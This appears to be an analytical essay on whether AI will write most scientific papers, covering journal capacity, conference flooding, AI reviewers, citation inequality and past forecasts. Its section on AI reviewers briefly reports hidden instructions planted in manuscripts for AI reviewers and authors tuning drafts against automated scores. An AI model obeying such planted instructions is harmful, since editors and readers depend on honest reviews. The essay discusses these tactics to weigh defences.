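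Cunningham expects editors to respond by rejecting up to 90% of manuscripts without review, compared with 50% now. At a 90% rejection rate, referees would have no extra work if submissions rose from 39,000 to 195,000, because 19,500 manuscripts would still go to review. Editors would have five times as many manuscripts to read and would make most of the decisions themselves. Cunningham thinks they would rely on the author's reputation and university, and would make more mistakes.

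The result depends on how much submissions grow and on whether journals add places.

| Assumption | Submissions | Places | Acceptance rate | Rejected without review, to keep referees' work constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 39,000 | 3,800 | 9.7% | 50% |
| Submissions rise fivefold | 195,000 | 3,800 | 1.9% | 90% |
| Submissions only double | 78,000 | 3,800 | 4.9% | 75% |
| Submissions rise fivefold and places double | 195,000 | 7,600 | 3.9% | 90% |

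If submissions rose fivefold, the journals would have to publish 19,000 articles a year to keep their acceptance rate at 9.7%. Even if they doubled the number of articles they publish, the rate would fall to less than half of today's.

Cunningham also describes the choice economists face as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves nearly everyone worse off. He estimates that going from three submissions a year to ten would cost an economist about $3,200 in submission fees and a Claude subscription. An economist who did this alone could expect to publish about one article a year instead of 0.3, if the extra papers were as good as the rest. If all 12,000 economists did it, they would spend about $38 million and still share the same 3,800 places. He suggests that economists might hold back if dozens of working papers on a researcher's website started to look like the output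 of a paper mill and count against their author.

Rejection also creates more submissions. In Jiang's simulation, authors whose manuscript an editor rejects without review send it straight to a similar journal, and try a lower tier after three such rejections. If editors reject half of all manuscripts this way, a manuscript goes to an average of 1.75 journals before it reaches a referee or drops a tier. If they reject 90%, the average rises to 2.71, so submissions would increase by 55% even if the number of manuscripts stayed the same.

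AI's share of the 3,800 articles depends on how well editors can tell weak papers from good ones. Suppose the 156,000 extra manuscripts are all AI-produced and the original 39,000 are all human-led. If editors accept both kinds at the same rate, AI's share is 80%. If they accept AI-produced manuscripts at a quarter of the human-led rate, roughly the gap that *Organization Science* found for abstracts with the most AI writing, the share is 50%. At a tenth of the rate, it is 29%.

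### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans expects editors to receive more bad papers but thinks they will be able to recognise and reject them quickly. He spent a year trying to produce papers faster with AI and concluded that he could not do so without losing quality. In his view, experienced researchers contribute a good sense of which approaches are likely to work, and someone who can supply that judgement once or twice a year cannot supply it ten times. He thinks papers written without it look different.

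Gans also expects journals to raise their standards. After computers made large regressions easy, economics journals came to expect much better evidence of cause and effect. If AI makes today's standard paper trivial to write, he expects authors to spend the time they save on harder tasks, so that a paper takes as long as before and uses more resources. He does not know what future economics papers will look like, except that people will have to be able to understand them. He argues that economists largely ignored large computer simulations of the economy because they could not understand what produced the results.

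Part of this argument depends on the limits of AI when Gans tried it, and models have improved quickly since. His point about rising standards would still hold with better models, because a selective journal can always ask for whatever is still hard to produce. The argument also fits the leading journals, his main concern, better than the rest. Most papers appear in journals that publish competent, routine studies, and those journals cannot easily demand a work of art.

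### Conferences that hold their acceptance rate steady

Unlike Cunningham's journals, the large AI conferences accept more papers when they receive more. In *Position*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated acceptance rates from 2021 to 2025. NeurIPS accepted 25.5% of submissions on average, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, even though submissions rose steeply. They argue that such conferences treat the rate as a target, and that someone could exploit this by submitting large numbers of weak machine-written papers that are meant to be rejected.

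Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and receives four papers, all by people. It accepts one. If eight worthless AI papers arrive as well, a quarter of 12 is three, and all three places go to the human papers. In general, if the conference accepts a share α of everything, and it receives N_h human papers and N_a AI papers that all fail, the acceptance rate for human papers becomes

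α × (1 + N_a / N_h)

which is 25% × (1 + 8/4), or 75%, in the example. AI wrote two-thirds of the submissions and none of the accepted papers, so this kind of flood would increase human-led output.

The argument assumes that programme committees would keep accepting the same share of papers even if the average paper got worse. A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of that, because a committee with a fixed standard would also have accepted a steady share if the mix of good and bad papers stayed about the same as conferences grew. Some rates have also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points at ICML and 3.2 at AAAI, a general AI conference.

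Someone who paid for such a flood would also share the benefit with every other author. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper and estimate that submitting it costs under a dollar. At a conference with 20,000 genuine submissions, 4,000 fake ones would cost up to about $13,000 and raise the acceptance rate for the genuine ones from 25% to 30%. An author with ten genuine papers under review would gain half an acceptance on average, which is a poor return. Only an organisation with hundreds of papers under review, such as a large paper mill, would have much to gain. However, weak papers from authors who hope to get in would have the same effect without anyone planning it.

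Shan and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- A submission fee, which the conference IJCAI has adopted for 2026, makes flooding expensive and could pay reviewers, but it also burdens researchers with little funding.
- Reviewing in two stages, as AAAI does, lets a conference drop the worst papers before they take up more time. Somebody still has to read them in the first stage.
- A reputation system would require unknown authors to find a sponsor, much like arXiv's endorsements, and would penalise everyone listed on a fraudulent paper.
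- Conferences could announce in advance roughly how many papers they will accept, whatever the number of submissions.

They think detectors can help but warn against relying on them, because authors can evade them by paraphrasing and a false accusation does serious harm. Announcing the number of places removes the motive for flooding most directly, since extra submissions no longer create extra places. The drawback is that a conference may have to reject good work in a strong year. Conferences would also become more like Cunningham's journals, with a fixed number of places and an acceptance rate that falls as submissions rise.

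### AI reviewers

If there are too few people to judge papers, software could do some of the judging. Individual reviewers already use it, as most of FARS's reviewers did, and Wang and colleagues note that AAAI ran a large official pilot of AI reviews for its 2026 conference. But according to Jiang, many journals are reluctant to use AI even to screen new manuscripts, because they worry about bias, transparency and handing editorial judgement to a machine.

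The AI Scientist's automated reviewer passes 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected and about 84% of those it accepted. If editors used it to screen the 195,000 submissions in Cunningham's scenario, and 10,000 of those deserved a referee, it would pass about 96,000 of the weak papers and 8,400 of the strong ones. Editors would still have about 105,000 manuscripts to read, nearly three times as many as today, and the software would have rejected 1,600 strong ones. Newer automated reviewers are probably better, but they would have to be much better to bring the workload back to today's level.

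Authors can also adapt to an AI reviewer. Researchers have found hidden instructions in public manuscripts, addressed to any AI that might review them. Less obviously, authors can run a draft through an AI reviewer and revise it until the score goes up, which can happen without any improvement in the evidence. If a weak paper has a 52% chance of passing, and an author tries three versions that pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. Verdicts on similar drafts would not be independent, so the gain would be smaller, but trying takes very little effort.

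Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on existing papers can make AI reviewers look more reliable than they would be once authors could adapt to them. They describe an arms race in which papers that are easier to produce lead to automated reviews, authors learn to exploit those reviews, and conferences respond with new rules. The evidence for the early steps is good, but much less is known about how authors respond to the new rules, so nobody can yet say which side will win.

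Avasthi thinks reviewers should examine the raw data, code and version histories that real research leaves behind, because these are harder to fake than prose. Increasingly, research also leaves a record of what AI tools did and who directed them. Honest authors can attach all of this easily, and software can check whether the statistics match the data. Experiments by Luo and colleagues support the idea, since an LLM with the logs and code caught far more faults than one with only the paper. But the approach works best when the whole study took place on a computer, because software cannot confirm, for example, that a chemist mixed the compounds. AI review will therefore probably add the most capacity in computational fields, where agents already write the most papers.

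### Rationing, expansion and papers on demand

Journals and repositories may keep rationing papers, as arXiv is doing for now and as Gans expects the leading journals to do by raising their standards. AI's share of published work would then stay low if the rejected papers were mostly produced by AI, but not if researchers used AI to produce the papers they would have written anyway. arXiv's limit of two papers a month leaves room for that, because most researchers write fewer. Rationing therefore makes it much harder for AI to reach a majority by adding millions of papers, but does little to stop it from doing so by taking over work researchers already do.

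Avasthi argues that repositories should expand to take narrow or unfinished work, with machines doing the checking. She thinks arXiv's limit makes the amount of science that becomes public depend on how much time volunteers have. If arXiv refused to expand, authors could post their work elsewhere, such as on AIxiv or their own websites. An AI majority could then come quickly in a count of everything public, because agents could publish with almost no restrictions. It would come later, or not at all, in the NCSES count of peer-reviewed papers. If journals expanded by relying on AI reviewers, NCSES would have to decide whether a review by software counts as peer review.

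The paper might also stop being the main way to share results. Cowen expects readers to generate the paper they want from an author's data and code, and Avasthi regards the paper as an arbitrary unit that science inherited from printed journals. Gans calls much of today's research "presearch", meaning that people answer questions before anyone asks them because answers take so long to produce. In his view, if anyone can get a paper-length answer from an AI system at once, journals have little reason to publish answers that nobody has asked for, and universities would stop rewarding people for writing them.

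In that case, a forecast about papers could be wrong even if it was right about AI. AI might carry out most analyses in economics, but no database would record them if they were private answers to individual readers. The remaining published papers might be the few that people still thought worth writing themselves.

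## Whether most papers would mean most of science

A forecast that AI will produce most papers implies that AI will do most of science only if AI's papers add as much to knowledge as everyone else's. Forecasters rarely state this premise, and the two forecasts are easy to confuse.

How much each paper has to add depends on how many there are. If AI produces a share S of all papers, and its average paper contributes v times as much as a human-led one, AI's share of progress is

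vS / (vS + (1 − S))

This is more than half when v is greater than (1 − S) / S.

| AI's share of papers | What an AI paper must contribute, relative to a human-led one, for AI to reach half of all progress |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times as much |
| 50% | The same |
| 75% | A third |
| 90% | A ninth |

Under this formula, AI could therefore do most of science by writing enough mediocre papers. But the formula works only if the papers' contributions can be summed, and often they can't, because a hundred papers that report the same finding contribute little more than one.

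### More papers, but not more progress

Paper output rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress stayed constant or slowed, and call this the "production-progress paradox". They rely on several measures of progress, all imperfect.

| Measure | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive papers, which later authors cite without citing the work behind them | A falling share of papers, though their number is roughly constant | Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold does not count as disruptive |
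| Different phrases in paper titles | Rose until the early 2000s, then stagnated | A field can advance without new vocabulary |
| Scientists' comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries | Recent ones seem about as important as those from early in the 20th century | Covers only the very best work |
| Share of Nobel-winning discoveries less than 20 years old | Fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Recognition may simply take longer |
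| Improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy per researcher | Falling | Total progress can continue while this falls |

Progress per paper has almost certainly fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the trend in total progress is less clear.

Whether AI papers would speed up science depends on why progress per paper fell. If the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work, AI could do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown and put more weight on overproduction. In their view, scientists can read only so many papers, so when thousands more appear, they fall back on the ones everyone already cites and miss unusual ideas. In that case, millions of extra AI papers would slow science down.

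AI could also read the papers and point people to the neglected ones, which would make attention less scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen by default, because they think search engines such as Google Scholar have made attention more unequal.

### How few papers receive half of all citations

Citations are a crude measure of what a paper contributes, because a much-cited paper may only review a field or describe a popular method. But they show how unequal papers are. According to *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), 28% of the 2005 papers in the natural sciences and engineering received 80% of the citations, as did 33% of those in medicine. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) gives a similar result for leading universities and journals, where 18% to 25% of papers received 76% to 82% of citations. The inequality is greater among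 the articles of world-leading scientists, such as Richard Feynman. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the top 1% of these articles received 30% of the citations and the top 10% received 71%.

From these figures, one can estimate how many papers receive half of all citations. Citation counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. A single figure, such as "28% of papers receive 80% of citations", is enough to determine the distribution's shape.

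| Papers | Estimated share that receives half of all citations |
|---|---|
| Medicine, 2005 | 10% |
| Natural sciences and engineering, 2005 | 8% |
| Leading universities and journals | 3–8% |
| Articles by world-leading scientists | 3–4% |

The assumption seems to hold well for the leading scientists, since the figures for the top 1% and the top 10% lead to nearly the same result.

If AI had produced every 2005 paper in the natural sciences and engineering except the most cited 8%, it would have received only half of the citations. If it had produced only the less cited half of the papers, it would have received about 8%. A forecaster who expects AI to write the routine papers first should therefore expect its share of influence to be much smaller than its share of papers.

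### Scientists who use AI, and the topics they choose

Even good papers add less if they crowd onto the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looks for such crowding in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, across biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from a title and abstract whether a paper used AI. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, with randomly chosen other papers for contrast. They then used the trained model to find more journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. AI experts labelled a sample of papers by hand as a check. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers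 that were right with the share of AI papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1.

It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. In most of them, people used AI as a method, for example to classify images or find patterns in measurements, so these papers are at most AI-assisted.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. As in the studies of LLM users, scientists chose whether to use AI.

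To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped the papers by similarity, as Zampa did with economics abstracts. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less space on the map than samples of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the comparison doesn't support so broad a claim. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole cannot have narrowed by anywhere near 4.63%. A gap of that size would matter much more if AI papers became the majority and replaced other work.

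Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results. But the papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited a non-AI paper.

Most of these data predate agents. Hao and colleagues date the generative AI era from 2023 and call their results for it preliminary. The study is weak evidence about papers that agents write, but its explanation for the narrowing probably applies to them too. How much scientists used AI on a topic depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on the topic's popularity or funding. Agents that cannot run experiments depend even more on existing data, which can lead to near-identical papers like the health survey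 ones.

### A simulated year of AI research

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Chicago tested what a literature written entirely by a language model might look like. They started with the real AI papers available on 1 October 2024 and simulated the next 12 months. For each simulated day, software chose how many papers would appear, put together teams of real authors, and picked the earlier papers that each team would build on. GPT-5 then wrote a title and abstract for each new paper. Later papers could build on these new ones.

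The researchers ran the simulation six times. Each month they sampled 100 of the generated papers, found the ten papers most similar to each, and had a language model score how closely the contributions matched. They did the same for real papers from that month.

The simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones, and they became less novel as the year went on. Most of the decline in novelty disappeared when the researchers compared the papers only with work from before the simulation. So a typical simulated paper was about as different from the old literature as a real one, but the simulated papers increasingly resembled one another. Their contributions therefore do not add up as the formula assumes.

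Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) traces the problem to the writing step. The simulated teams and the earlier papers they drew on were more varied than real ones, but GPT-5 turned these starting points into similar ideas.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem. A single model, GPT-5, wrote every paper, whereas real researchers use different models and give them different instructions. It produced only titles and abstracts, and ran no experiments that could have taken the work in an unexpected direction. Systems like The AI Scientist check new ideas against existing papers, which should remove some of the repetition. The simulation also covers only AI research, with a model that is now more than a year old.

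Human researchers also cluster around the same topics. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in computer science had become more concentrated on a few keywords since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People wrote nearly all of the papers in the study. The sociologist James Evans co-authored this study, PreScience and the *Nature* paper, so the three are not fully independent, although their data and methods differ.

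### Famous problems and replications

AI could still make most of the important discoveries. A few exceptional papers can raise the average enormously, and AI has begun to write some. In early September 2026, it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026). In November, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help, ABC News reported. If one such result is worth 10,000 routine papers, very few would be enough to offset a mass of mediocre work.

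AI could also check the existing literature on a scale that people never could. Programmable Mutter, discussing Hall's experiment, notes that replication is important but tedious and earns little prestige. Many errors are mechanical. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2016 study that found errors related to Excel, which turns some gene names into dates, in one in five genetics papers. They also found that misuse of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Hall put the cost of having an agent extend his voting study at about $10. At that price, rerunning the analyses of a million papers would cost $10 million.

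The larger obstacle is getting the data. Researchers had promised to share the data behind 1,800 biomedical papers, but for 93% of those papers they did not. At that rate, agents could rerun only about 70,000 of the million. Repeating an experiment from scratch would still need a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have built tests of whether agents can reproduce published results, also warn that such tools will do little unless journals and funders start rewarding people for finding errors.

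Even so, replication may be the most useful thing agents could do for science in the next few years. It would hardly show up in a count of papers, because most successful replications do not need their own paper.

### The Fields medallists' reply

Many mathematicians deny that solving famous problems amounts to leading the subject. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

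The statement says that when a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. It adds that if a company has a model solve the problem and rushes to announce the answer, that later work may never happen. More than 7,200 people signed the statement within five days.

The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a practical version of the argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He writes that an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all", and that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. He compares these solutions to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which has had little influence because other mathematicians could not follow it.

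Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. He explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians have always valued understanding as a means to solving problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and did not want to tell its members that their attitude was wrong.

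*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding change, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what institutions asked for.

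The medallists' argument is strongest in pure mathematics, where a result may have no use except to help people understand something. In medicine, a drug that works is valuable even if nobody knows why. Cohn would answer that people without understanding do not know which question to ask next. In an example from Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted new ones perfectly without leading anyone to radio, which came out of Maxwell's theory. Cohn's complaint about explanations may not last, though, since developers can train models to explain as well as to solve.

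If the medallists are right that solved problems are only a proxy for understanding, then papers are a worse proxy, and a forecast about the number of papers deserves even less weight than one about solved problems.

### Leading in one but not the other

AI is most likely to lead in papers but not in discoveries in fields where the data are public and the methods are standard. Health surveys and routine policy evaluation are the clearest cases. AI could write most of the papers on these subjects within a few years, while the findings that change medical practice or policy still come from new trials and new data that people collect.

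The reverse could happen in mathematics. A few teams with powerful models could settle the best-known problems while thousands of mathematicians went on writing ordinary papers with some help from AI. Mathematics was already close to this in late 2026, at least if a proof counts as a discovery before people understand it.

In drug development, AI's share of the papers could understate its share of the discovery, perhaps by a wide margin. If AI chose the target and designed the molecule, it might deserve most of the credit for a new medicine. But the published record would consist largely of laboratory tests and clinical trials that people ran, and a company could keep AI's part of the work secret.

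## How similar forecasts have fared and how to judge a new one

It is too early to score most forecasts about AI's share of research papers. But many forecasts about AI's abilities have come due since 2024, and so has a closely similar one about computer code.

### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with several groups' forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that if a leader said something would happen in six months, the best assumption was six to 18 months.

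Todd joined the expert panel LEAP in August 2025. His forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
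| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes part of his error to thinking in percentage points. When a score grows by steady doublings, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. AI's share of papers would be as easy to misread. After a seemingly trivial rise from 1% to 2% in a year, fewer than six more doublings of AI's output would give it a majority of papers.

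Other reviews found forecasts to be more accurate. Epoch AI graded a survey about progress in 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was fairly close on most other benchmarks and 20 points too low on one. Some bold forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025, has AI take over programming and then surpass people at everything during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

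Most of these forecasts were about what models can do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. AI's share of papers depends partly on its ability and partly on what researchers and journals do. The record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to write competent papers in more fields sooner than experts think, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AI writing most papers.

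### A Millennium Prize Problem and a leading journal

In the summer of 2025, LEAP (2025) asked its panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The experts' median was 10% by the end of 2027. Bazir reports a median of about 20% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report 60% by 2040. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026 and helped a mathematician prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

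One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was a mistake. It is only three-to-one evidence for a 60% forecast over a 20% one. But the panel's misses on benchmarks were in the same direction, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Other forecasts were worse. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, and he cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Schmidt said so in July 2025.

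The exact wording of such a forecast can also determine whether it comes true. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which stood at 31% in July 2025, requires a single AI system to produce a formally accepted proof. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. The Riemann proof meets LEAP's wording but probably not Metaculus', because a mathematician took part.

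The Metaculus question about an AI-written paper in one of the 50 highest-ranked journals opened in 2022. Its median forecast was June 2029 in January 2025, September 2028 in both February and August, and February 2028 in November. The November figure appears on the page of Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024). In ten months, the expected wait roughly halved, from 53 months to 27, but with only 22 or 23 forecasters, one or two people could have caused much of that change.

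The question was still open in November 2025. It might stay open even after a journal publishes such a paper, because nobody will report it if its authors hide AI's role. The biomedical papers that a detector judged to be entirely AI-generated did not disclose AI's role.

### Ninety per cent of the code

The closest precedent is a forecast about the share of code that AI would write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in a public interview on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, how it should fit with other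 code and whether its design was secure.

Three days later, a photo caption in Fortune (2025) reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. The article kept his "may", but someone who read only the caption would have seen a much bolder forecast.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, so whether his forecast came true depends on the definition. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considers only Anthropic, which is a charitable reading of the forecast. The estimates in the first three rows are from that article. "Merged" code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase.

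| What counts | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| New code at Google, subject to engineers' approval | 75% | April 2026 |
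| Code by respondents to an industry survey, with AI generating or significantly assisting it | 42% on average | 2025 |

The two later Anthropic figures come from the company's *When AI builds itself* and its share prospectus, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

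If Amodei's forecast was about merged code at his own company, which is the most natural reading that favours him, it missed its September 2025 deadline by a wide margin. It probably came true between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he made it, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders. No figure in the table suggests that it has come true yet for all professional programming.

Amodei judged his forecast about code more generously. Redwood Research quotes him saying in October 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he limited the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research objects to this assessment more than to the forecast. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size is respectable for a ten-year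 forecast, but it is longer than the entire period covered by the forecast about code.

### More code than software

If programmers kept writing as much code as before, a 90% AI share would mean ten times as much code in total. The increase at Anthropic was larger, with each engineer contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Europa Press.

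The gain in useful work was much smaller than the rise in code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought an earlier eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. The median respondent in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, which Anthropic thought was a little high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

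These figures come from different parts of 2026, so the ratios between them are rough. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap outside Anthropic. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by 180%, each release took more than twice as much of it as before (2.8 / 1.3). The bottleneck formula gives a 30% gain if AI took over only 23% of the work behind a release.

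A manuscript is like code a programmer has written, a published paper is like a release, and a citation is like a download. If research followed the same pattern, AI would increase the number of manuscripts a lot, publications much less, and citations least of all.

Papers differ from software in ways that could make this gap smaller or larger. Universities count papers, so a researcher can gain from one that nobody reads, while a company gains little from a program that nobody downloads. That should make the number of published papers rise more than releases did. But most papers in the NCSES count need an editor's approval, while a programmer can often release a program without outside approval. An error in a paper can also go unnoticed for years, whereas faulty software tends to fail visibly.

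The percentages also mean different things. AI can write 90% of the code in every program while people closely direct each one. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that at 90%, "you need just as many software engineers". A paper produced this way could be AI-assisted, so AI could write 90% of the words in the scientific literature without executing the research for most papers.

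### What makes a forecast unreliable

Amodei's forecast had a number and a deadline, but he did not say what the 90% was a share of. The same omission would make a forecast about "most papers" useless, because counts of the world's papers differ so widely. A forecast without a deadline is worse, because the forecaster can always say that the event has not happened yet.

Even when a forecast specifies the total that AI's share is measured against and sets a deadline, someone has to decide whether the event occurred. Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written* required AI to have written more than 90% of a paper in a reputable journal by the end of 2024. If nobody knew exactly how much people had contributed, wide reporting that AI wrote the paper would be enough, so a persuasive press release could have settled the question.

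Forecasters can also make errors of reasoning. One is to infer from a single successful demonstration that AI will produce most papers. Another is to extend a trend when the next step in the process has not sped up. For example, when coding activity nearly tripled, a forecast that releases would triple too would have been too high by a factor of more than two.

A forecaster having something to sell is a reason to adjust the forecast, but not to ignore it. By Todd's scoring, company leaders were more accurate than independent superforecasters, and allowing up to three times as long for their predictions to come true would have corrected most of their optimism. Their accounts of their past forecasts deserve more suspicion. Academics have interests too, since those whose careers depend on writing papers may prefer to believe that AI cannot write them.

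Readers also need to know exactly what question a forecaster answered. Murphy and colleagues' experts forecast that 23% of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, at first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress. A critic pointed out the difference in November 2025, and the institute changed the report's wording.

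For example, two experts could both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and that otherwise none will. The other is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

A long enough track record helps in judging a new forecast. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions in public. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand, which the tally does not show. Forecasts that give probabilities are more informative, but it still takes about a hundred questions to tell whether events that someone rates at 70% happen 70% or 60% of the time.

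### Two forecasts put to the test

Andy Hall has suggested that one researcher could write "thousands of empirical papers" a year, which is a confident forecast about AI-executed papers. The best-known expert figures are LEAP's medians of 25% to 30% for "AI-engaged" papers.

| Test | Hall | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated whole | None, only one researcher's output | All papers in physics, materials science and medicine, separately |
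| Deadline | None | 2030 |
| Resolution criteria | None | AI terms in abstracts, but the list of terms is not public |
| Basis | Mainly his own experience with Claude Code | Judgements of 277 experts |
| Possible bottlenecks | Checking and journal space, which he leaves out | Few, since a keyword costs nothing to add |
| Something to sell | He is an academic, not an AI developer | 57 of the experts work in industry |
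| Concerns papers that AI produced | Yes | No |

Neither Hall's remark nor LEAP's median is a usable forecast of AI producing most scientific output. Hall's remark is about the right kind of paper but fails most of the tests, while LEAP's median, which passes most of them, is about the wrong kind.

Hall's remark could become a testable forecast if it included a date and numbers. For example, someone might predict that in 2028 at least 500 social scientists will each make public more than 1,000 AI-executed papers. That would be over 500,000 papers, several times the yearly output of economics, and each author would far exceed arXiv's current submission limit. Such numbers make it easier to see how much researchers would have to produce and repositories would have to accept.

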